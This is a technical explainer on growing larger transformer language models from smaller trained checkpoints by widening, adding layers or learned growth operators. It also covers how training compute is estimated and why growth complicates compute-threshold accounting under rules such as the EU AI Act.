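# Growing larger AI models from smaller checkpoints: methods, compute counts and lineage records

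## Checkpoints, model size and training compute

In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) turned a 32-layer language model into a 48-layer one. They built the larger model by copying layers from the smaller one, with their trained weights, and then trained it further.

Engineers call this practice model growth. The smaller trained model is the parent model, the larger one is the grown model, and the growth operator is the rule that computes the grown model's starting values from the parent's trained values. Growth can save a lot of computation, because the grown model begins with much of what its parent learned. But anyone who counts only the last training run misses earlier computation that the grown model benefits from. The amount missed and the chance of tracing it later depend on what the developer copied.

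### The parts of a transformer

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine with an input to produce an output. Most current large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length d, often several thousand. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through the layers in order, and a final matrix converts it into probabilities for the next token.

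Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several parallel attention heads, each of which compares the current token with earlier ones and takes information from those that match. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from length d to a larger length f, often four times d, applies a simple nonlinear function and returns the vector to length d. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Normalization steps rescale the vector to keep its entries in a steady range.

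This design makes it mechanically easy to add layers. Every layer takes in and puts out a vector of length d, so a copy of layer 20 fits after layer 20, after layer 32 or anywhere else, though the resulting model may not work well. Changing d is harder because nearly every matrix in the model has d as one of its dimensions.

The parameter counts below are for a common design in which the feed-forward block has three matrices. They follow *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

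| Part | Parameters | With f = 4d |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block, per layer | 4 × d × (heads × head size) | 4d², if heads × head size = d |
| Feed-forward block, per layer | 3 × d × f | 12d² |
| Normalization, per layer | about d | negligible |
| Vocabulary matrices, once per model | 2 × d × vocabulary size | unchanged |

A model with d = 4,096, 64 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens therefore has about 17 billion parameters, a quarter of them in attention. The chapter's figure is 16 billion because of rounding earlier in the calculation. Model size grows in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the layers about doubles it, and doubling d and f together about quadruples it. Depth expansion adds layers, and width expansion enlarges them by adding units, heads or vector dimensions.

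Adding layers increases a model's parameter count by a smaller proportion than its depth, because the vocabulary matrices stay the same size. In the experiments of *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025), adding 16 layers to a 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta produced a model with 11.5 billion parameters, rather than the 12 billion that a 50% increase would give.

All of this describes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are those that a single token passes through, which are attention, the chosen experts and any parts that all tokens share. The total can be many times the active count. *InfiX-V1* (2026),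 a technical report from InfiX AI on a model grown in four steps, lists 209.6 billion total and 14.4 billion active parameters for that model, and 1,571 billion total and 47.9 billion active for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Checkpoints and starting weights

Models usually start training with weights set to small random numbers, which is called random initialization. InfiX AI, for example, used a standard deviation of 0.006. The weights are random because two units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive the same updates, so they stay identical throughout training unless there is some other source of randomness. The same problem arises when a growth operator copies units.

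During a long run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. If the run crashes, they lose hours of work rather than weeks, and they can also branch several later runs from one checkpoint. To resume training exactly, they also need the state of the optimizer, the procedure that uses error signals to update the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares. A weight's gradient is how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to that weight would change the error. A full checkpoint therefore holds about three numbers per weight, compared with one in a weights-only checkpoint. Public releases usually contain only the weights, so a developer who grows a downloaded model usually has to start the optimizer fresh.

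Very little of the parent's optimizer state appears to survive growth. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), a study of growing mixture-of-experts models, compared Adam's first moments before and after growth on the weights that both models share. Between 2,000 and 16,000 steps after growth, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The first moment would drift in any run, because at common settings it mostly reflects the last ten or so steps. The result still means that the weights hold what the parent learned, and an inspector trying to connect a grown model to its ancestor will probably get little from the first moments.

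### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training process performs. It is an amount, unlike a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. For a dense transformer a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting what happens at one weight for one token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's output, the weight multiplies an incoming number and the product goes into a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition.

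The backward pass then computes the gradients, and it costs twice as much because every matrix takes part in two calculations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a report on models of satellite data, sets the steps out for a layer with n weights in a matrix W, input x, output y and error ℒ:

- forward: y = xWᵀ, at 2n operations
- gradient for the input: ∂ℒ/∂x = (∂ℒ/∂y)W, at 2n operations
- gradient for the weights: ∂ℒ/∂W = (∂ℒ/∂y)ᵀx, at 2n operations

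The backward pass computes the gradient for the weights, which the optimizer uses to update them, and the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below uses to continue the calculation. Together these take four operations per weight and token. The forward pass takes two, for a total of six.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. One can also calculate training compute from the hardware, as chips × time × operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Training the Commission's example would therefore require about 400 such chips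 for a week, or 800 if they ran at half their rated speed, which is more realistic. The hardware method is attractive to an outside checker because it doesn't require knowing the model's shape.

The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which involve no weights. The compute they need per token rises with the context, the length of text the model has in view. By the per-token formula derived in *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code, they would add about an eighth to the compute of the 17-billion-parameter model above at a context of 8,192 tokens. The usual condition for ignoring this term, which *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) takes from earlier work on scaling laws, is that the width d exceed one twelfth of the context length. The Commission's guidelines give a similar condition in a footnote, but compare one twelfth of the context length with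 the number of parameters instead of the width. Any billion-parameter model passes that test at any context below 12 billion tokens, so the condition as printed excludes nothing in practice and looks like a mistake.

Another difference arises because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes this extra forward pass in its compute calculation, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A hardware log will include the extra third, which 6ND omits.

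For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of active parameters, since a token uses no compute in the experts it skips. InfiX AI trained its model on 13.36 trillion tokens before the long-context stages. The formula gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations with the final 14.4 billion active parameters, but 1.7 × 10²⁵ with total parameters. Even the lower figure is too high, because the model activated fewer parameters before it grew.

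### Why developers grow models

One reason to start with a smaller model is that it takes less compute to train. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model half the size needs half the compute per token. A large model also wastes some of its capacity early in training. *InfiX-V1* makes the argument using scaling laws, the measured relationships between loss (the model's prediction error) and size, data and compute. The best model size grows with the compute budget, so a model of fixed size is "too large early on and too small later". This is a good reason to try growth, but the laws come from models that researchers trained separately at each size, so they don't show whether a small model's weights are a good starting point for a large one.

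The arithmetic is simple in any case. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) gives it for a run of T steps with B tokens per step that switches from a small to a large model at step τ:

C = 6B(τN_small + (T − τ)N_large)

Suppose a developer trains a 4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, grows it to 8 billion parameters and trains it on another trillion. The prior compute, spent on the parent, is 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, and the additional compute, spent after growth, is 4.8 × 10²². The total is 7.2 × 10²², compared with 9.6 × 10²² for training the larger model on all 2 trillion tokens. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, six times the tokens times the average number of active parameters over the whole run. The average here is 6 billion, which gives the same total. Recording only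 the last run would understate the total by a third.

The other reason is that trained models already exist. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes how researchers train one network after another, each a modification of the previous best. At that time, a large network could take a month to train, and starting each one from random weights throws away what the last one learned. Today the existing model may be a finished language model that cost millions of dollars, and *Beyond Sunk Costs* treats growth as a way to get further use out of that spending.

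The reason for growing a model affects how its compute can be counted. A developer who plans growth from the beginning runs every stage and has the logs, but one who starts from a published checkpoint may know little about the compute behind it. For example, Kim and colleagues at Upstage, a South Korean company, started with weights from Mistral 7B, which another company had trained.

### Compute thresholds

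Some regulations depend on a model's total training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and evasion is hard because reducing compute generally makes a model less capable. Growing a model from a smaller one makes evasion easier if the count covers only the final run. A developer might train a 32-layer model in one job and grow it into a 48-layer model in another, using 6 × 10²⁴ operations each time. Each job would fall below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would exceed it. A cloud provider would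 see two jobs on models of different shapes, perhaps months apart, and could not tell from chip-hours alone that the second model started from the first. This can happen without bad intent, since engineers normally run such projects as separate jobs. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train reused weights, but a verifier can include it only if someone has linked the jobs.

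## Widening a network by copying or adding units

Widening a layer requires choosing weights for units that the parent model didn't have. Random weights of ordinary size disrupt what the network has learned, because the new units send noise into the next layer. In *Net2Net*, Chen and colleagues avoided this by making the new units copies of existing ones. Most later widening methods are variations on their operator, Net2WiderNet, or fix problems with it.

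### Copying a unit

A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. The weights in that sum are its incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are the ones that the next layer applies to its activation. To widen a layer from n units to q, Net2WiderNet does the following:

1. It keeps the n old units and picks one of them at random for each of the q − n new places. Some units may get several copies and others none.
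2. It gives each new unit the incoming weights of the unit it copies.
3. It divides the outgoing weights of each copied unit equally among the original and its copies.

In symbols, let W hold the incoming weights and V the outgoing ones. Let g(j) be the old unit that fills place j, and c(i) the number of places that old unit i fills. Then the new weights are

W′[k, j] = W[k, g(j)]  and  V′[j, h] = V[g(j), h] / c(g(j))

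Suppose two units have activations (3, 5) and outgoing weights (2, 4). The next layer receives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. After the operator copies the second unit, the activations are (3, 5, 5), and the weight of 4 is split into two weights of 2. The next layer still receives 3 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 26. The copy has the same incoming weights as the original, so their activations are equal on every input and the network's outputs don't change. A growth operator is function-preserving if the grown model gives the same outputs as its parent until training resumes.

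Any other values specific to a unit must be copied with it. For example, batch normalization, which is common in image networks, has a learned scale for each unit. If a new unit took its incoming weights from one unit and its scale from another, its output would match neither unit's.

Function preservation lets the grown network start at its parent's level of performance. It also lets engineers train all the weights at once, whereas some older methods froze the old weights to protect them from the untrained new ones. Chen and colleagues tested the operator on Inception, an image classifier. They cut its channels so that most layers had 30% of their usual parameters, trained this narrow network, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network learned faster than one padded with random weights and reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch.

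### Why equal copies stay equal

Because step 3 divides the outgoing weight equally, the copies start with identical weights and receive identical updates, a symmetry that random initialization normally prevents. In the example, suppose the error rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in the output of 26. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight then equals the unit's activation, which is 5. The gradient for each incoming weight is the product of the outgoing weight of 2, the slope of the nonlinear function and the input, all of which are the same for both copies. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent moves both outgoing weights from 2 to 1.95 and changes both sets of incoming weights by the same amounts. The copies stay identical throughout training, so the three-unit network can compute only what a two-unit network could.

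Changing the optimizer doesn't by itself make the copies diverge. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *SPARKLING* that the copies stay equal under Adam if their running averages start equal. The same holds for Muon, a newer optimizer that rebalances the update of a whole weight matrix at once, because equal blocks in its input produce equal blocks in its output.

As one remedy, Chen and colleagues add a little noise to every copy except the first, so the grown network only approximately matches its parent. They consider the noise unnecessary if training uses dropout, which gives the copies different gradients by switching off random units at each step.

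*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) keeps the match exact by dividing the outgoing weights unequally. The 4 in the example could become 1 and 3, and 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 is still 26. The gradients of the two copies' incoming weights are then in the ratio 1 to 3, so the copies diverge during training. Adam probably slows this down, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant ratio between the copies' gradients.

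Yu and colleagues leave the copied weights unchanged but change how the optimizer treats them. The optimizer keeps its running averages for the original weights and starts those for the copies at zero. The copies also temporarily get a higher learning rate, which climbs to 1.3 times the current rate over 250 steps and then declines. Treating both halves alike, by either resetting the averages for all the weights or duplicating them along with the weights, gave worse results.

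Yu and colleagues compared the remedies on a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion parameters, about half a billion of them active. They doubled the inner width of its experts after 100 billion tokens of training, then trained it on another 100 billion.

| Treatment | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No widening | 2.3673 |
| Equal copies, no remedy | 2.3276 |
| Opposite noise on the two copies | 2.3256 |
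| Uneven division, random ratios | 2.3234 |
| Uneven division, 1 to 2 | 2.3180 |
| Separate optimizer state and learning rate | 2.3153 |
| Full width from the start | 2.3096 |

A fixed 1-to-2 division, which is trivial to implement, closed about half of the gap between untreated copies and a model trained at full width throughout. The optimizer treatment closed about two thirds. The differences are small and come from one setting, so the ranking may not hold in others. Even with untreated copies, the wider model had a much lower loss than the narrow one. If the copies had stayed exactly equal, the wider model could not have computed anything the narrow one couldn't, so they probably became somewhat different without treatment.

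### Adding units that start with no effect

Instead of copying units, one can add new ones and cancel their initial effect. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, start from a general condition. Leaving out nonlinear functions, a layer with matrix G can become two layers with matrices F₁ and F₂ without any change in output if

G = F₂F₁

Widening the layer between the matrices F₁ and F₂ adds rows B to F₁, which hold the new units' incoming weights, and columns A to F₂, which hold their outgoing weights. The product becomes F₂F₁ + AB, so the output stays the same if AB = 0. Wei and colleagues set whichever of A and B has fewer weights to zero and fill the other with random numbers.

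In the running example, the new unit could have random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0. If its activation were 7, the next layer would still receive 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 + 7 × 0 = 26. The gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the activation, 7, so that weight changes at the first step. The gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, 0, so they start changing only at the second step. If the incoming and outgoing weights were all zero, none of them would ever change with a common nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the incoming weights are zero, the widened network matches the original exactly as long as the function returns zero for an input of zero, which ReLU does but the older sigmoid function, which returns one half, does not.

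Units added this way have no symmetry problem because their random weights differ, but they start without any learned features. A copied unit starts with a useful feature from the parent, although the network already has that feature. In a small test on the CIFAR-10 image set, Wei and colleagues widened a network with 82.81% accuracy. Their method brought it to 83.09%, while Net2Net ended at 82.70%, a difference too small to show which method is better. They also state that Net2Net can widen only networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. That limit doesn't follow from how the operator works, since two units with equal inputs have equal activations whatever the function is. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, accordingly requires only that the function give equal outputs for equal inputs.

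Painter also proposes adding units in pairs with the same random incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that the added terms cancel. For example, an activation of 7 might contribute 7 × 3 and 7 × (−3). No weight has to be zero, and the gradients of the two units' incoming weights have opposite signs, so the units become different at the first training step.

### Heads, the residual stream and normalization

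In a simple network, each layer can copy a different set of units. Transformers allow less freedom, because all their blocks read from and write to the same residual stream. If entry 900 of the wider stream is a copy of entry 17, every block has to write the same number to both, and every block that reads the stream has to divide its original weights for entry 17 between the two. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) worked out these conditions in *bert2BERT*, which adapted Net2Net to BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in masked words.

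Widening an attention head by copying its entries changes how it attends. A head compares tokens by multiplying two short vectors entry by entry, summing the products and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length. Copying every entry would double the sum but multiply the divisor by only √2, so every comparison score would be √2 times as large. *bert2BERT* and *LEMON* therefore copy whole heads, so that each copy attends exactly as the original does, and divide the weights of the output matrix that follows.

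Normalization is the harder problem. LayerNorm, the version in BERT, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned scales. Any new entry can change the average and the standard deviation, and through them all the old entries. A two-entry vector shows the effect, before the learned scales:

| Vector | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|
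| (3, 5), the original | (−1, 1) |
| (3, 5, 3, 5), every entry copied | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| (3, 5, 5), one entry copied | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) |
| (3, 5, 0), a zero added | (0.16, 1.14, −1.30) |
| (3, 5, 4), the average added | (−1.22, 1.22, 0) |

Under layer normalization, copying every entry the same number of times leaves the normalized values unchanged. Copying only some entries, or adding zeros, shifts them by amounts that depend on the input, so no fixed correction can undo the change. RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent language models, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the average. Copying only some entries is still inexact under RMSNorm, but adding zeros only multiplies the old entries by a constant that depends on the two widths, and the learned scales can absorb it.

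Chen, Yin and colleagues accepted the normalization error, which was small when they measured it. When they doubled the width of a 12-layer BERT from 384 to 768 dimensions, the loss stayed at 1.89. Widening from 512 to 768, which copies only half the dimensions, raised the loss from 1.67 to 1.70. For the same 512-to-768 widening, copying the old weights and filling the rest at random gave a loss of 6.45, compared with 10.42 for a wholly random network.

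They then deliberately gave up exactness. Their preferred operator takes the new units' weights from the next layer up in the parent instead of the same layer. Neighboring layers have similar functions, so the new units fit reasonably well, and they differ from the old units, which prevents the symmetry. Models widened this way trained faster than those widened by plain copying. Taking weights from the layer below worked less well, and the best mix of layers remains an open question.

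Wang, Su and colleagues made width increases such as 512 to 768 exact, using the method in the last row of the table above. Adding an entry equal to the average of the others doesn't change the average, but it shrinks the standard deviation by a fixed factor. After normalization, the old entries grow by a factor of √(new width / old width), or √(3/2) in the example, and the added entry is zero. Multiplying the old entries' learned scales by the inverse, √(2/3), restores (−1, 1). To produce the average, the method gives the layer before the normalization extra output units whose weights are the average of the existing units' weights. It works with all the common placements of LayerNorm in a transformer.

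### Cloning the whole vector

Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, took a more restrictive but simpler route for models that generate text. Their method, HyperCloning, repeats the entire residual stream vector, so that x becomes (x, x). Normalization is then exact, at the price of allowing only whole multiples of the old width. A matrix W that reads and writes the stream becomes four blocks:

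| | Reads first x | Reads second x |
|---|---|---|
| Writes first half | W/2 | W/2 |
| Writes second half | W/2 | W/2 |

Each half of the output is Wx/2 + Wx/2 = Wx, as before. The final matrix, which produces the token probabilities, has twice as many inputs but the same number of outputs, so it needs only one row of two blocks.

Other block values also preserve the function. Samragh and colleagues tried a diagonal form, with W in two opposite corners and zeros elsewhere, and added noise that cancels in the sum to both this form and the four equal blocks. All of these versions beat random initialization on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The diagonal form gained least, and noise added little to the four equal blocks, so the method uses equal blocks without noise.

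That seems to contradict the symmetry argument, which assumes perfectly symmetric training. Samragh and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between initially equal blocks fell from 1 during training in most of the layers they examined. Right after cloning, half of each matrix's singular values (the strengths of the independent directions it acts on) were zero, so the matrix used only half its capacity. After training, the singular values resembled those of a model trained from random weights. The researchers suggest that dropout separated the copies, but they did not isolate the cause. Small irregularities in real runs may be enough to break the symmetry, though relying on them is risky because the *SPARKLING* comparison suggests that copying without deliberately breaking the symmetry leads to a higher final loss.

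Although HyperCloning preserves the parent model's function, the cloned models lost accuracy early in training before they recovered and overtook models trained from random weights. A 5.3-billion-parameter model learned faster when it was made by doubling the width of a 1.3-billion-parameter parent than when it was made by quadrupling the width of a 350-million-parameter one.

Other researchers used HyperCloning in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of adapting language models to new languages. They doubled the width of a 180-million-parameter model, which increased its size to 572 million parameters. The count rose about threefold instead of fourfold because the vocabulary matrices, a large part of such a small model, only doubled in size. The researchers tried widening the model before a final stage of English training and after it, just before training on the new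 language. Widening at either point is easy because it needs only a weights file and no changes to the training program.

### Widening in the middle of a run

Most earlier experiments that widened a network during training did so in the first 10–30% of the run, before using the smaller model had saved much compute. Yu and colleagues set out to make widening work halfway through. They fix the symmetry and also argue that growth should keep the typical size of the numbers inside the network constant, as measured by the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries. In current transformers, normalization controls the size of a block's input but not its output. If widening doubles the size of a block's output, the block will contribute twice as much to the residual stream as it did when the later layers were trained.

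Adding inputs to a layer adds terms to the sum that produces each output, which changes the output's size. If the new inputs or their weights are random, the terms are unrelated and the variance of the sum grows in proportion to their number. Multiplying the weights by √(old width / new width) then keeps the output's RMS constant. Copying both an input and its weights produces two identical terms, whose sum has four times the variance of one term. If a fraction c of the original inputs is copied once, the total variance grows by a factor of (1 − c) + 4c = 1 + 3c, and multiplying the weights by 1/√(1 + 3c) keeps the RMS constant.

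For a doubling, c is 1 and the factor is ½, which matches Net2WiderNet's equal division. For smaller expansions the two rules differ. If half the inputs have copies, Net2WiderNet halves the weights of those inputs and leaves the others unchanged, while *SPARKLING* multiplies all the weights by about 0.63. *SPARKLING*'s rule keeps the overall size of the outputs constant but not their exact values. Its derivation assumes that the terms are independent and average out to zero, which is only roughly true of a trained network.

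When Yu and colleagues widened models without the rescaling, the loss jumped less at growth but ended higher. The size of the jump generally did not predict the final result well. Copying both incoming and outgoing weights preserved the function exactly, but did worst among the rescaled starts until the separate optimizer treatment broke the symmetry. With that treatment, it reached a final loss of 2.3153. A start with zero incoming weights and copied outgoing weights, much like network morphism, reached 2.3154 with the same treatment. So once the symmetry is broken, whether new units begin as copies or with no effect seems to make little difference to the loss. The full method saved up to 35% of training compute compared with training at full width from the start.

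Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, drop function preservation. They multiply all the parent's weights by 0.4, pad the matrices with zeros to the new size, and add random noise to every entry. This changes the outputs, so the grown model starts out worse than its parent. In their experiments on language models of up to 610 million parameters, it recovered within a few steps and went on to reach a lower loss than models grown with Net2Net. They argue that shrinking the inherited weights leaves the new units more room to learn than cloning does, because cloned weights keep the model close to what the parent could already do.

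Their comparison assumes that a developer has the parent's weights but not its optimizer state, as with a downloaded model. Yu and colleagues had both, and found that keeping part of the state helps. The best choice may therefore depend on whether the optimizer state was saved. The results from 2026 suggest that exact function preservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good final model. It is still useful for checking the code, because an engineer can run the parent and the grown model on the same text, and any real difference in output is a sign of a mistake.

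### Growth as a linear map

Apart from added noise, all these operators do the same kind of thing: each weight of the grown model is a sum of the parent's weights, multiplied by fixed coefficients. With the weights of each model written as one long list, the general form is

θ_large = M θ_small

where M is a matrix of coefficients. Copying puts a 1 in M, dividing among copies puts in a fraction, and padding with zeros leaves a row empty. The division in the running example is

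(2  4) × [1  0  0 ; 0  ½  ½] = (2  2  2)

with a semicolon between the rows of the second matrix.

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, propose learning the coefficients instead of fixing them by hand. Their method is called LiGO, for linear growth operator. A full M is out of the question. Even for a toy network of six 512 × 512 matrices that grows to twelve of 768 × 768, it would have about 11 trillion entries. LiGO therefore widens each matrix W separately, as

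W_new = B W Aᵀ

where B mixes the rows of W to make new outputs and A mixes its columns to make new inputs. A further small table of coefficients blends the widened layers to form additional ones. In the toy network this takes about 4.7 million numbers. Because the blocks share the residual stream, LiGO uses the same mixing matrix wherever they read from it or write to it, which reduces the count further. With the right coefficients, the formula reproduces Net2Net's copying exactly.

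To find good coefficients, the method runs 100 steps of ordinary training in which only the coefficients change and the parent's weights stay fixed. It then computes the grown model's weights once, discards the coefficients and trains the model as usual. For a BERT model that grew from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768, the 100 steps took 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, a negligible amount beside a main run of up to 400,000 steps. Training the coefficients for 10,000 steps instead shortened the main run only slightly, saving less computation than the extra steps used. When Wang, Panda and colleagues expanded only the width of BERT, LiGO did better than direct copying, function-preserving copying and the *bert2BERT* method of using weights from the next layer.

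LiGO optimizes the loss directly, so it does not have to preserve the parent's outputs. Its growth step is also harder to reconstruct than those of HyperCloning and Net2WiderNet. Someone who has the parent checkpoint can repeat HyperCloning from a one-line description, and Net2WiderNet from a list of the copied units and any added noise. Repeating LiGO requires the learned coefficients, because each weight in the larger model can be a blend of many of the parent's weights. The developer has no further use for these coefficients once training of the larger model begins.

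## Adding layers by insertion, stacking and depth up-scaling

Adding layers avoids most of the bookkeeping that widening requires, because a new transformer layer fits anywhere in the sequence of layers. The remaining choice is what the new layer should compute when training resumes. A layer that has no effect keeps the grown model's outputs exactly the same as its parent's, while a working copy of another layer changes them, usually for the worse, but lets training build on what that layer has already learned.

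### Layers that start with no effect

In the paper that introduced Net2WiderNet, Chen and colleagues also described an operator for depth, Net2DeeperNet. It replaces one layer, h = φ(Wᵀx), where φ is the nonlinear function, with two:

h = φ(Uᵀφ(Wᵀx))

The new layer's weight matrix U starts as the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged, and training can then change it. The network's output stays the same if applying the activation function φ twice gives the same result as applying it once (φ(φ(v)) = φ(v)). ReLU meets this condition because its outputs are never negative and it leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The sigmoid doesn't, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into about 0.62. If the network uses batch normalization, engineers also run training data through it to estimate the mean and spread of the activations, then set the new layer's scale and offset to undo the normalization.

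Unlike widening by copying, this operator needs no added noise, because each new unit passes on the output of a different unit in the layer below. Chen and colleagues tested it on Inception. Wherever the network had a certain pair of convolutional layers, they added two more such pairs. The deeper network reached good accuracy much faster than one with random starting weights.

In a transformer the condition on φ disappears, because a block whose output is zero leaves the residual stream as it was. *LLaMA Pro* (2024), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, uses this to extend Meta's Llama 2 7B. Let A(x) stand for what the attention heads compute and F(x) for the inner activations of the feed-forward block, both including normalization. Each block ends by multiplying its result by an output matrix, W_O for attention and W₃ for the feed-forward block. If both matrices are zero,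 the layer's output y is

y = x + A(x)·0 + F(x)·0 = x

The result is exact because these blocks have no bias terms, which would add constants even when the matrices are zero. All the other weights in the new layer are copied from the layer below. As in network morphism, the zeroed matrices begin to change at the first training step, and the weights that feed into them begin to change at the second.

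An earlier method instead zeroed the scales of the normalization steps. This also preserves the function, but *LLaMA Pro* shows that it can stop a Llama feed-forward block from learning. The block multiplies two projections of its input entry by entry. When the input is zero, both projections are zero, and so is the derivative of their product. The scales therefore receive no gradient and stay at zero.

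LLaMA Pro divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four and added a zeroed copy of each group's last layer after it, giving 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. It froze the original layers and trained only the eight new ones on code and mathematics. Scores rose from 13.1 to 28.7 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and from 46.9 to 47.9 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by training all of Llama 2 7B's weights on 500 billion tokens, scored 33.5 on HumanEval but only 31.1 on MMLU. The two projects used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but the results are what one would expect if freezing protects old abilities.

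Freezing layers saves less compute than the number of trained parameters suggests. Ordinary training takes six operations per weight per token, and freezing a weight removes only the two that compute its gradient. In frozen layers below the lowest new layer, the two that pass gradients downward are also unnecessary. By this count, training *LLaMA Pro* on 80 billion tokens took about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. Applying the 6ND formula to only the paper's 1 billion trained parameters would give 4.8 × 10²⁰, less than a fifth as much. The token count is uncertain because the paper reports 80 billion, but its 15,900 steps of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens come to 67 billion.

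### Which layers to copy, and where to put them

Most depth methods copy layers without zeroing anything. They differ in which layers they repeat and where the copies go. For a parent with layers 1 2 3 4, the methods discussed here produce these orders:

| Method | Order of layers after growth |
|---|---|
| LLaMA Pro, one new layer per pair | 1 2 2° 3 4 4° |
| Stacking, two copies | 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 |
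| Interposition | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 |
| Gradual stacking, two layers at a time | 1 2 3 4 3 4 |
| MIDAS, two layers at a time | 1 2 1 2 3 4 |
| LIDAS, two layers at a time | 1 2 3 2 3 4 |
| Depth up-scaling, trimming one layer from each copy | 1 2 3 2 3 4 |

The mark ° means that the copy starts with zeroed output matrices.

Stacking is the oldest of the copying methods in the table. Gong, He and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, trained a 3-layer BERT for 50,000 steps, then stacked two copies of it and trained the 6-layer model for 70,000 steps. They stacked that model in the same way to get 12 layers and trained for another 280,000 steps. The final model reached about the same loss as a 12-layer BERT trained from scratch for the same total of 400,000 steps, and took about a quarter less time to train.

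They also tried a function-preserving start, in which the layers in the upper half of the model had zeroed output matrices and random weights elsewhere. The model learned slowly, and the method saved no time. Adding noise to the zeroed matrices didn't help. The random weights were probably the cause, because the attention heads in the new layers never learned useful patterns. *LLaMA Pro* avoids this problem by zeroing the output matrices but copying trained weights into the rest of each new layer.

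A developer can also stack more than two copies in one step. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) trained a small model on 10 billion tokens and then stacked four copies of it. It also compared four growth operators (copying, learned mappings, zeros and random weights) in both depth and width. Copying in depth gave the fastest training, narrowly ahead of the learned mapping and zeros, while new layers with random weights did worse than training from scratch.

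Interposition, which puts each copy directly after its original, does better than stacking when the parent has had more training. *Beyond Sunk Costs* compared the two methods by growing checkpoints from different points in the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, 700 million of them active. They performed about equally until the parent had used roughly 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, after which interposition was better. That is the optimal compute for a model with 700 million active parameters under the Chinchilla rule, a common estimate that the best balance between size and data is 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now usually train small models far beyond that. Much of the earlier evidence for stacking comes from parents with little training. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Stacking Your Transformers*, for example, grew from a quarter-depth parent that had been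 trained on only 10 billion tokens, or roughly six per parameter.

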